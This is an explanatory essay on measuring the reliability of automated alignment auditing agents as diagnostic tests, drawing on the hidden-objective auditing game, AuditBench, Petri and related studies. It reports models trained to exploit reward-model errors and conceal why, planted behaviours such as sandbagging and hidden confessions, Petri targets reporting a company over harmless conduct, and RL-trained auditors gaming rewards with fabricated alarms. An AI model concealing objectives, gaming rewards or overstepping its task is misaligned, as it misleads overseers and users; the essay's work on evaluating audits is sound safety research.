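# Reporting the reliability of automated alignment auditors as diagnostic tests

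## Auditing agents and diagnostic accuracy studies

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for behaviour or aims that its developers did not intend, such as flattery of users, deception or a concealed goal. The auditors usually begin without knowing which of these, if any, the model has. Researchers at first did this work by hand, but AI companies now leave much of it to auditing agents, which are AI systems that investigate another model (the target model) and report what they find.

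These findings matter when a company releases a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), which reports the model's safety testing, begins its summary of the alignment assessment with the result of an automated behavioural audit. The card for Mythos 5.2 also contains such an audit, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail. Anyone who relies on these results needs to know how often the agent misses a real problem and how often it reports one that is not there. Doctors need to know the same about blood tests and scans, and medical researchers measure it with diagnostic accuracy studies. The terms and reporting rules of those studies fit auditing agents with few changes.

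### The 2025 auditing game

Researchers cannot score an audit of an ordinary model because they do not know what it should find. They therefore build a model organism, a model with a deliberately planted behaviour, and see whether auditors find that behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes such an exercise with four human teams.

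The model organism was built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chat model. Chat models learn partly from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings to score their answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and scoring answers lower if they advise a visit to the doctor. The researchers continued the chat model's training on paper abstracts, company memos and webinar transcripts, written by a language model, that presented these errors as established fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 errors and to conceal the reason. The finished model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, whether or not users benefited.

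The researchers used the remaining five errors to check that the planting had worked. The model had never been rewarded for exploiting these errors, yet it exploited them substantially more often after the training than before. The researchers also placed an article about a new reward-model error among unrelated news articles and asked the model about one of the unrelated ones. The model adjusted its answer to suit the new error, and did so more than when the article attributed a bias to mathematicians or academic reviewers. These checks matter because the exercise depends on the organisers knowing what is wrong with the model.

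The exercise was an auditing game in which only the model's makers knew the answer. The auditors could explore freely for about a day, after which the organisers would name one odd behaviour, ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. Each team had to explain it and list every other behaviour with the same cause. A report counted as correct if it traced the behaviour to reward-model errors that the model had learned about, and if it named more than 90% of the 52 behaviours. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining data they had received.

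| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Inspected the model's internal features while it processed a sentence about concerning behaviour | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Catalogued odd behaviours, then traced them through internal features | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Started the model's answers for it until it mentioned reward models, then searched the data for such terms | 10 |
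| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

The "features" in the table come from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The hours are the time until a team discovered that the model had learned about the invented errors. Team 4, which had no training data to search, named fewer than 15% of the odd behaviours and never found their cause, although Marks and colleagues are confident that questioning alone could have revealed it.

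Three successes in four attempts do not give a usable success rate of 75%, because the teams differed in size, background and access, and all four examined the same model. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

The organisers also could not get a better estimate by running the game again with the same people, because a human auditor who has learned the answer cannot be used in that game again. They had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but on the first day an auditor in New York found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of the team, who were in California, had woken up. The organisers then split the team in two, separating that auditor and everyone else who had seen the solution from the rest.

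### Agents in place of the teams

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents do the human teams' job. They wanted to reduce the labour involved, since the four teams had spent more than 110 researcher-hours on a single model, and they saw a risk that unassisted people would fall behind as developers produced more models with more behaviours to check. They also wanted to make auditing easier to validate. Human auditors vary in skill, there are too few experts for a statistically meaningful sample, and each can play a given auditing game only once. An agent can start from an identical state any number of times, with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can estimate how often it succeeds and compare its average results with and without a particular tool.

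*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Because of this volume, METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, and then had to decide how far to believe it.

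Bricken and colleagues built three agents, each with a different output. The *investigator* takes over the task of the human teams. It can chat with the target model, search its training data and inspect its internal features, and it returns a diagnosis of what the model does wrong and why. In the auditing game of Marks and colleagues, it succeeded in 13% of runs on its own and in 42% when a further agent pooled the findings of many runs. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had used this game while developing the agent.

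The *evaluation agent* starts from a behaviour that a researcher has already described and produces a test for it: a set of prompts, the code to run them, and an analysis of how often the target model shows the behaviour. The researchers tried it on ten models. VentureBeat reported that each model's system prompt (the text a model receives before any conversation) instructed it to behave in one particular way, such as deferring excessively to the user. The agent's tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. This agent does not search for unknown problems, so its 88% measures something different from the investigator's 13%.

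The *breadth-first red-teaming agent* searches widely but not very deeply, holding hundreds of probing conversations with the target model in parallel. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent made two attempts at each of 255 starting instructions, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. A person still had to read the transcripts and decide whether they revealed a problem, so the seven-of-ten result reflects the combined performance of the agent and its human reader.

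Anthropic publicly released Petri, a tool of this broad kind, in October 2025. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short plain-language description of a situation to test. An auditor model turns it into a scene by writing the system prompt, playing the user, and inventing software tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach if the target model does not respond as hoped. A judge model then reads and scores the transcript. In one series of scenes, the target model worked as an assistant inside a fictional company. It was given a routine task, such as summarising documents, and evidence of wrongdoing was hidden among the files. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

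Petri's first release came with 111 seed instructions. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170, with conversations of up to 30 turns. It also lists 38 dimensions for the judge, including unprompted sycophancy and awareness of being tested. The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and justifies the score in writing, citing particular messages. A full run takes a few hours. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over Petri's development in 2026 from Anthropic, which has used the tool in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri as a leading tool in automated evaluation and notes that it has been extended from exploring behaviours to measuring their frequency.

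Petri's scores need more interpretation than the investigator's diagnosis. Someone has to decide whether a score of 6 for deception counts as a positive result, just as a laboratory sets the blood-sugar level above which it reports diabetes. When Petri examines a model before release, researchers have not planted a problem in it, so there is no known answer to compare the score with. Evidence about Petri's accuracy has to come from other runs, on models whose condition the researchers know.

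### What a diagnostic accuracy study measures

A diagnostic accuracy study applies a test to a group of patients, independently establishes which of them have the disease, and counts how often the two results agree. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard terms. The *index test* is the test under evaluation. The *target condition* is the disease or state it should detect. The *reference standard* is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. The term "gold standard" should be reserved for an error-free reference standard, which few fields have.

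For an auditing agent, the target model takes the place of the patient. The index test is the agent together with its tools and instructions, which are included because they change its results. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning the auditing game. The target condition is the behaviour the audit should find. The reference standard is the evidence establishing that the model has this behaviour. In a model organism, that evidence is the record of its training plus checks like those on the five unrewarded errors.

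Each audit then falls into one of four cells. In an invented example, an agent audits 50 models once each and returns a yes or no. Twenty of the models have a planted behaviour. The other 30 are clean models, which resemble the first group but lack the behaviour.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent flags the model | 14 (true positives) | 3 (false positives) |
| Agent passes the model | 6 (false negatives) | 27 (true negatives) |
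| Total | 20 | 30 |

*Sensitivity* is the probability that the audit flags a model that has the problem. To estimate it, divide the true positives by all models with the behaviour:

sensitivity = 14 / (14 + 6) = 14 / 20 = 70%

*Specificity* is the probability that the audit passes a model that does not have the problem. The estimate is the number of true negatives divided by all models without the behaviour:

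specificity = 27 / (27 + 3) = 27 / 30 = 90%

The agent raises false alarms on the remaining 10% of clean models. Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, so neither can be worked out from the other. Neither calculation uses the proportion of affected models in the study, here 20 in 50. However, Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting and with how patients present. Similarly, if the 20 planted behaviours had been more obvious, the same agent would have found more of them. Medical researchers call this effect spectrum bias.

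### Why medicine adopted reporting guidelines

A percentage such as 70% is therefore of little use to readers unless they know which cases the researchers tested, how they chose them and what they counted as positive. Reviewers found that, for a long time, medical papers on test accuracy often left out essential parts of the method such as these, and that some authors presented their results with unwarranted optimism. Medicine responded with reporting guidelines, which list the minimum that every paper of a given type should contain. They require researchers to disclose enough for others to judge the risk of bias and decide whether the result applies to their own patients, but they do not prescribe how to run the study.

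The reporting checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies is STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, which a group of researchers and editors published in two dozen journals in 2003. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* describes the original version, which had 25 items and a diagram of the flow of patients through the study. Bossuyt and colleagues extended it to 30 items in 2015. Under one of these items, a study should report the counts in all four cells of the cross-tabulation, in addition to any percentages. In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, a version for medical tests that use AI, which has 18 new or modified items.

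The effect on published papers has been modest. Evaluations of the 2003 list found that papers reported 1.4 more items on average. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 accuracy studies of bedside ultrasound in acute care. They reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five cited STARD in their methods. A checklist does not guarantee complete reporting, but it lets a reader see what is missing.

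### One column of the table

Auditing studies usually summarize an agent's performance as a *detection rate*, the share of audits of affected models that count as successes. In the invented example, this is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The detection rate estimates sensitivity and uses only the left-hand column.

A second agent might also flag 14 of the 20 affected models, but flag 18 of the 30 clean ones too. Its detection rate would again be 70%, but its specificity would be 40% (12 of 30). The first agent's alarms are correct in 14 of 17 cases and the second's in 14 of 32, so more than half of the second agent's alarms would send researchers looking for a problem that does not exist. An agent that ignored the evidence and flagged 70% of models at random would also have an expected detection rate of 70%, with an expected specificity of 30%. An agent that flagged every model would have a detection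 rate of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

Much of the published evidence gives no separate false-alarm rate. The auditing game of Marks and colleagues used one model, which had a hidden objective, and the teams knew from the outset that something was wrong with it, so they could miss the fault but could not raise a false alarm about a healthy model. The investigator's 13% and 42% come from the same game, and the red-teaming agent's seven out of ten counts only planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of 56 models, but all of them have a hidden behaviour. The evaluation agent's 88% includes results from models without the behaviour, but it combines misses and false alarms into one number. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study that gives both results separately, reports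 that a person working with an auditing agent identified three sabotaging models and did not flag two benign ones.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) shows what happens when only the left-hand column counts. Rosu and Wang trained auditing agents by rewarding their results. In one early version, the reward rose with how concerning the target model's behaviour appeared. In another, the agent was rewarded for identifying a planted behaviour, and every target model had one. Both agents earned rewards without doing the work, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang then based the reward on a comparison between two investigations of the same target model, but they still had to mix in target models with nothing planted to keep false positives low.

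## Defining the audit, a successful detection and the true answer

The agents that Rosu and Wang trained behaved differently when the scoring rule changed. A published detection rate also depends on the scoring rule, as well as on the auditor's tools and instructions and on how researchers established the right answer. Researchers need to make these choices before the first run, because afterwards they can see which ones give a better rate.

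### What to fix before the first run

For an auditing agent, the index test consists of the auditor model and its exact version, the tools, the token budget, the starting instructions, the role people play, and the rule for a positive result. Changing any of these changes the test, just as two laboratories that use different cut-offs for the same blood test are evaluating different tests.

Each of these can change the result. In AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the same auditor model different tools, and its success rate ranged from 22.3% to 58.0%. The token budget limits how many ideas the agent can test before answering. The instructions may state that a hidden behaviour exists, which rules out "nothing is wrong" as an answer. People can also be part of the audit, and the red-teaming agent would be a different test without the person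 who reads its transcripts.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) fixed these things in advance in *RECLAIM*, which addresses the related problem of whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. Before any agent ran, they chose one result from each of 100 papers and set the value the agent had to reach and a limit on computing time. For one paper, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy, within a stated tolerance, on a particular set of satellite images. They also froze the grading rules before grading began.

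In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed their rule for a successful detection after seeing the outputs. An introspection adapter is a small add-on to a model's weights, trained to make the model describe behaviours it has learned. The researchers tried it on two models that another team had trained to underperform on purpose. The resulting descriptions did not cleanly match the true ones, so the researchers counted any claim of deliberate underperformance instead. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of responses, against 15.8% for comparable models without the behaviour. The researchers disclosed the change, and the difference is a useful lead. But a rule chosen this way needs a test on fresh models before anyone quotes the result as an accuracy figure.

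### Three tasks called detection

Researchers use "detection" for three tasks of very different difficulty.

| Task | What the agent has at the start | Correct answer for an affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | A model that may or may not have a problem | Something is wrong |
| Naming | A model, often with the information that it has a hidden behaviour | A description that matches the planted behaviour |
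| Confirming | A model and a description of the suspected behaviour | The model has this behaviour |

An agent can flag a model correctly and still misname the problem. One AuditBench behaviour, Increasing Pep, makes a model much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The investigator agent read summaries that directly described this escalating enthusiasm, but identified the behaviour as sycophancy. A study that scored only whether the agent flagged the model would count that run as a success, but AuditBench counted it as a miss.

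Naming also needs a rule for how exact the description must be. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained new models on the outputs of AuditBench models to see whether the copies would disclose the hidden behaviour more readily. They then showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few answers from a copy or an original and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. Given three answers, it identified at least the topic in 78% of attempts on the copies and 38% on the originals. This standard is lenient, because "unusual views on AI regulation" would count for a model that argues against specific AI laws, even though the answer doesn't state whether the model supports or opposes regulation.

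The auditing game of Marks and colleagues set a stricter standard, since a team had to uncover the hidden objective behind the model's odd behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to a replica of that model. Across 100 questions, the adapter surfaced 16 of the model's 52 behaviours, but the model never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. This result clearly fails the game's standard, but it would count as a success under a rule that accepts any planted behaviour.

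Confirming is easier because the auditor starts with the answer and only has to check it. The evaluation agent built by Bricken and colleagues, which reached 88%, works this way. So does the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, by Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026). They write blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and briefly train the target model on them, updating only a small share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should start to show it openly sooner than one that lacks it.

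They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When they updated 5% of the weights, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large earlier search had found in the model. The method may well find behaviours that conversation misses, but an auditor has to think of a behaviour, such as fabricating code runs, before writing the examples needed to test for it.

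An auditor's success rate at confirming a behaviour therefore cannot be used as its success rate at naming one. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this difference in their own benchmark. When the agent audited a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, an interpretability tool returned features about competitive-programming problem formats. Anyone who already knew the behaviour would have recognised the clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

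### How AuditBench defines its test

AuditBench is a naming test, and its current paper specifies nearly everything a reader needs.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Target models | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta |
| Auditor model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Tools | Ordinary chat, alone or with one of 12 further tools |
| Budget | 25,000 tokens written by the agent, not counting tool outputs |
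| Instructions | A specific misaligned behaviour is present, and the agent must find it |
| Human part during the run | None |
| Repeats | 16 runs for each model with each set of tools |
| Positive result | At least one of up to ten descriptions matches the planted behaviour |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The 56 models come from 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and then concealed in two ways (14 × 2 × 2). Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety, appear only when the relevant subject comes up.

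To plant a behaviour by demonstration, the researchers trained a model on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. Every target model plays the part of PRISM-4 during the audit.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore collected conversations in which a model had confessed and used another model to rewrite them without the confession. In one version of the training, the target model imitated the rewritten conversations. The other version, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), used the rewritten answers as examples to follow and the original confessions as examples to avoid.

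Each set of tools gets 56 × 16 = 896 runs. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs (about 318) with chat alone and 58.0% (about 520) with the best tool. That tool has a second model write many fragments of raw text, which the target model continues outside the usual chat format. There, the target may produce material that it has learned to keep out of its answers. Both rates are averages over models whose difficulty varies greatly with the behaviour and training method.

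### What ten guesses do to the rate

The 58.0% is the share of lists that contain a match, and the share of correct statements is far lower. If every list had ten entries and every successful list had one match, about 1 in 17 of the agent's statements (5.8%) would be correct with the best tool, and about 1 in 28 with chat alone. A developer would have to investigate every statement to find the correct ones.

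Sheshadri and colleagues give no success rate for a single guess, and the pooled rates do not determine it. If the agent's most confident description were always the matching one whenever there was a match, the one-guess rate would also be 58.0%. At the other extreme, suppose that the ten guesses were independent and equally good. Each would then need only an 8.3% chance of being right:

1 − (1 − 0.083)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58

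The equivalent for chat alone is 4.3%. The true one-guess rates probably lie between these extremes, which are very far apart. A study can measure the rate directly with little extra work by having the agent rank its descriptions and reporting how often the first one matches.

Ten is also a large number when there are only 14 behaviours. Each occurs in four models, so an agent that had memorised the list and always named the same ten would succeed on 40 of the 56 models (71%) without asking any questions, which is better than the best tool. Haiku 4.5 did not receive the list, but the benchmark has been public since March 2026 and the agent's instructions mention PRISM-4, so an auditor model with more recent training data might recognise the exercise. Prasanna and colleagues point out that their blind auditor's training data ends before AuditBench appeared.

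The rule suits the benchmark's main purpose of comparing tools, because all tools face it. A real investigator would also follow several leads, and the target models may have other oddities that a single guess could identify instead. But these figures don't measure the sensitivity of an audit that ends in one diagnosis.

### Dating the figures

In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported rates of about 37% for chat alone and above 50% for the best tools. The current paper's rates differ partly because some of the target models have changed. The researchers had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour that nobody had planted, and it found one reproducible fault. In a fifth of the transcripts, the target model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply. Nearly all of the affected models had been trained with KTO.

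The fault arose because 11.2% of the training pairs, on average, mistakenly trained the model to imitate a user's message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. On a small test of the worst-affected model, the fault fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%. A citation of "AuditBench" without a version can therefore refer to either of two sets of models.

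This complicates comparisons with later work. In April 2026 Shenoy and colleagues reported 59% for an agent with their adapter and 53% for the next-best tool. The current paper's best tool scores 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may have shrunk from six points to one, or its score may have changed too. Finding out would require running the adapter again on the current models.

The 59% came from giving the benchmark's standard investigator a better tool. No result with a stronger auditor model appears to have been published by early December 2026. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025 and was the smallest Claude model of its generation, so both pooled rates describe a weak auditor by current standards. A stronger auditor might use the tools better. For example, Haiku 4.5 never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It is unknown how much better tool use would raise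 the success rate.

### Is the planted behaviour really there?

The training record is only part of the reference standard, because training can fail or only partly succeed. If the record were the whole standard, an auditor would be marked wrong for missing something that is barely present in the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked each model with 50 conversations designed to bring out its behaviour. A language model scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated the share that scored at least 5. All 56 models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama model did, so the training had an effect, but a model could still show its behaviour rarely. The test conversations came from the same procedure as the training conversations, so models trained by demonstration were tested on conversations similar to those they had learned from. Marks and colleagues had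 a harder check because they could test for the five unrewarded errors.

Kane and colleagues filtered the AuditBench models they used in their own study. They took the versions built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, and kept only those that showed the behaviour clearly enough compared with the original Qwen model. They registered this criterion beforehand, and seven models went into the study. Dropping weak models helps define the target condition only if it happens before the audits, because dropping them after the agent has missed them artificially raises the detection rate.

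The opposite problem is a behaviour that nobody planted. Llama 3.3 had its own quirks before this training, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. They acknowledge that an agent may therefore report something true and troubling that is not the planted behaviour, and that this complicates the rule for success. For example, an agent that reported the fault in the KTO models would have described the model correctly but failed to match the answer key. To limit such cases, the instructions rule out some answers, including formatting artefacts and ordinary limits of ability.

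### Errors by the grader

Even with a sound answer key, a judge has to decide whether the agent's description matches it. In AuditBench the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sees the true behaviour and the agent's list and returns a 1 or a 0. Its instructions are to reject vague or general observations. Sheshadri and colleagues report no comparison of its verdicts with human judgements.

A grader can reject correct descriptions or accept incorrect ones, and long lists make false matches more likely. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect descriptions. For a list of ten incorrect descriptions, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the agent actually succeeds in 30% of runs and the grader accepts every correct description, the reported success rate would be 30% + 0.7 × 9.6%, or about 37%.

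Some behaviours are prone to false matches because their descriptions resemble what any chat model might say under pressure. Prasanna and colleagues put leading questions to a model with no planted behaviour and had Sonnet 4.5 score the answers against all 14 AuditBench behaviours. Sonnet 4.5 counted 9% of the answers as confessions of Emotional Bond, a secret wish to make users attached, and 6.5% as confessions of Self Promotion. When pressed to name a goal, the model with no planted behaviour often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer.

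People can check the grader directly. Salunkhe and colleagues also used a language model to grade their runs, and had three people score all 396 runs that had started, one person per run, using the same rules and without knowing the model's scores. The F1 score for agreement on which runs had succeeded was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 is high only if most of the grader's positive verdicts are right and it also finds most of the runs that really succeeded.

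Checking with a second language model is cheaper but less conclusive. *Omokage* (2026) describes an AI investigator that analyses how other agents write programs for graphics processors. A system from a different company repeated the analysis for 180 sessions by Claude models, in case a Claude-based investigator was biased towards them. The two systems differed 87 times on whether a session's final result agreed with the bottleneck it had named. In 67 of these cases, the second system answered "unknown" where the first answered yes or no. A comparison like this shows where two systems differ but not which is right, and both can make the same mistake.

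Researchers can also test the grader on answers whose correct verdict they know. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) does this for the program that scores an agent benchmark, using controls such as an episode in which the agent accomplishes nothing. The paper then introduces seven faults into the scoring program, such as making it pass everything, to test whether the controls detect them. For an auditing study, suitable controls would be a paraphrase of the true behaviour, which the grader should accept, and an accurate description of a different planted behaviour, which it should reject.

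Some disagreements between an audit and its human raters come from different definitions, so checking the facts won't resolve them. *KernelAudit* (2026) examines whether AI-written programs for graphics processors do their own computation or call existing libraries for it. In one handwritten program, library code accounted for 99.6% of the computing time. The audit flagged it, but both human raters called it clean because their rules permitted declared use of libraries. Seven such disagreements lowered the measured specificity, although everyone agreed on what the programs did. An alignment auditing study has the same problem if its grader and human checkers use different definitions of, say, excessive deference to users.

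### Blinding and tuning

Blinding means withholding information that could bias a judgement, such as the answer or someone else's verdict. The auditing agent must not be told the planted behaviour. The grader has to be told the behaviour, but should not be told which tool produced the list, since an expectation that one tool does better may lead it to score that tool's vague answers more generously. AuditBench meets this condition because the grader's prompt contains only the behaviour and the list. Human checkers should not see the grader's verdict before giving their own.

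Researchers can also leak the answers while developing an agent. When they adjust its instructions and keep the version that scores better on the test models, they tailor it to those models. The investigator's scores of 13% and 42% may be too high for this reason, although Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic took precautions against overfitting.

AuditBench has a milder form of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the 56 models, covering six behaviours, for developing tools and choosing settings such as the strength of an intervention on the model's internal activity, which kept the other 44 models out of this tuning. But the published results appear to include the 12, since the run counts given for two of the six behaviours cover all four models with each behaviour.

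Even if the best tool had succeeded in every run on the 12 development models, its rate on the other 44 would still be (0.58 × 56 − 12) / 44, or about 47%. The real figure is surely closer to 58%, and separate rates for the two groups would show exactly what it is. The pooled 58.0% is also the highest of 13 results, so it is a slightly optimistic forecast of the tool's performance on new models.

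Research on detecting computer intrusions has more obvious examples. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines the published code of several detectors. ThreaTrace repeats its training until it finds more than 80% of the labelled attacks in the test data and more than 70% of its alarms are correct. Orthrus scores every saved version of its model on the test data and reports the best result. These detection rates partly reflect the developers' choices, which readers can discover only from the code.

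### Audits without a single target condition

Someone who audits a new model before release wants to know whether anything is wrong with it, not just whether it has a particular behavior such as Increasing Pep. There is no answer key for that question. One could object that the diagnostic framework therefore fits only artificial exercises, since an open-ended audit has an unlimited number of target conditions, while a test for diabetes has one.

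The framework can handle part of this. A chest scan also reveals many conditions, and researchers can measure its accuracy for each one separately. In an auditing study, they can likewise check whether the agent's report names each planted behaviour. The unit of the study is then one model paired with one behaviour, so a model with several planted behaviours contributes several pairs. Each behaviour gets its own four-cell table. The agent's search can remain open-ended, because only the scoring has to be specific.

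Findings outside the list need a separate procedure. Some may be real faults in Llama 3.3 and others may be invented, so they should not all be counted as false alarms or all as successes. A person who does not know which agent made the claim can try to reproduce the behaviour in both the target model and the model it was built from. If both show it, the behaviour is real but was there before the planting.

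The rest of the objection stands. A study of 14 behaviours estimates how often an agent finds those 14, and perhaps similar ones. It cannot estimate the probability that an audit has found every problem, because nobody can sample from problems that no one has thought of.

### Verification bias

Verification bias is the error in sensitivity and specificity that arises when a test's result influences which cases get checked. It affects audits because people tend to check what the agent has flagged and leave the rest alone. In medicine, it happens when the reference standard is unpleasant or expensive. For example, doctors take biopsies from patients with a suspicious scan and send most of the others home, so the cancers that the scan missed are not counted.

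This problem doesn't arise with model organisms, because their makers know the status of every model whatever the auditor concludes. It does arise when researchers evaluate an auditor on material without a known answer, such as transcripts from ordinary use. Checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases doesn't solve it, because that also distorts the result.

A hypothetical auditor examines 1,000 cases and flags 10% of them. The problem is present in 80% of the flagged cases and 3% of the unflagged ones.

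| | All 1,000 cases | Sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, problem present | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged, problem absent | 20 | 20 |
| Unflagged, problem present | 27 | 3 |
| Unflagged, problem absent | 873 | 97 |
| Sensitivity | 80 / 107 = 75% | 80 / 83 = 96% |
| Specificity | 873 / 893 = 98% | 97 / 117 = 83% |

The sample includes every flagged case but only one in nine of the unflagged ones. It therefore leaves out eight ninths of the misses, which raises sensitivity from 75% to 96%. Specificity falls because the sample also leaves out most of the correctly passed cases.

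Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They studied systems in which several AI agents discuss a patient like a team of specialists. An automated auditor checked the discussions for ten kinds of failure, such as ignoring a medical image. To validate the auditor, the researchers randomly selected 40 cases for each kind of failure, 20 that it had flagged and 20 that it had not, for a total of 400. Three medical experts judged each case, and the majority decided. The researchers reported an average sensitivity of 0.965 and said the auditor rarely missed a failure.

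The auditor had 48 false positives and 6 false negatives. Of 200 flagged cases, then, 152 were right (76%), and 6 of the 200 unflagged cases were misses (3%). These shares are sound estimates for flagged and unflagged cases chosen in this way. The sensitivity also depends on how often the auditor raises a flag in the first place:

sensitivity = (flag rate × share of flags that are right) / (flag rate × share of flags that are right + share unflagged × share of those that are misses)

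In the main study, the auditor flagged 4.59% of cases for neglecting an image or other required input. Putting 76% and 3% into the formula gives a sensitivity of about 55% for this failure. The same calculation gives about 83% for unsupported factual or visual claims, which were flagged in 16.63% of cases, and above 99% for agents that merely repeat their first opinion, which were flagged in 98.42%. These figures are rough because the 76% and 3% are averages over all ten kinds of failure, but they show that 0.965 describes the validation sample and not the 14,400 cases on which Zhu and colleagues later used the auditor.

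The remedy is to weight each checked case by the number of cases it represents. In the invented example, each unflagged case in the sample represents nine, so the three misses become 27 again and the sensitivity returns to 75%. *KernelAudit* weights its 120 human-rated programs according to how they were selected. Weighting can change the result substantially. In one set of results in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the checked sample appears to contain 14 detected flaws and 6 missed ones, which would give a sensitivity of 70%, but the published value is 25%. These figures fit a design in which people checked all 38 flagged cases but only 125 of the 857 unflagged ones, so each miss counted almost seven times.

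Weighting also magnifies the effect of chance, because each unflagged case that is checked represents many others. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the auditor was best at detecting agents whose medical specialty did not suit the case. Its F1 score of 0.974 corresponds to 19 correct flags out of 20 and no misses among the 20 unflagged cases. But the true share of misses among unflagged cases could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At this failure's flag rate of 22.71%, the sensitivity would then be 67%. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the experts would have had to check about 300 unflagged cases and find no misses.

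## Choosing the models to audit and avoiding spectrum bias

A detection rate can mislead even when the ground truth is correct, because some models are much easier to audit than others. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in four groups of models and varied only the training. Averaged over all sets of tools, their agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. The same agent would therefore score more than twice as high on a benchmark built only from the easiest group as on one built only from the hardest.

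### Spectrum bias in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of studies to find out why many diagnostic tests had turned out to be worthless after an optimistic introduction. They identified two main problems. Researchers did not always establish the true diagnosis independently of the test result, and they chose patients from too narrow a range, which can make a test look better than it is.

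A narrow range has this effect because most diseases come in degrees. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, every test makes some errors and is most likely to misclassify people close to the dividing line between sick and healthy. A pregnancy test used in an antenatal clinic would involve few such people, because most women there are either definitely pregnant or accompanying someone who is. In the wider community, the test would also have to detect pregnancies that had only just begun.

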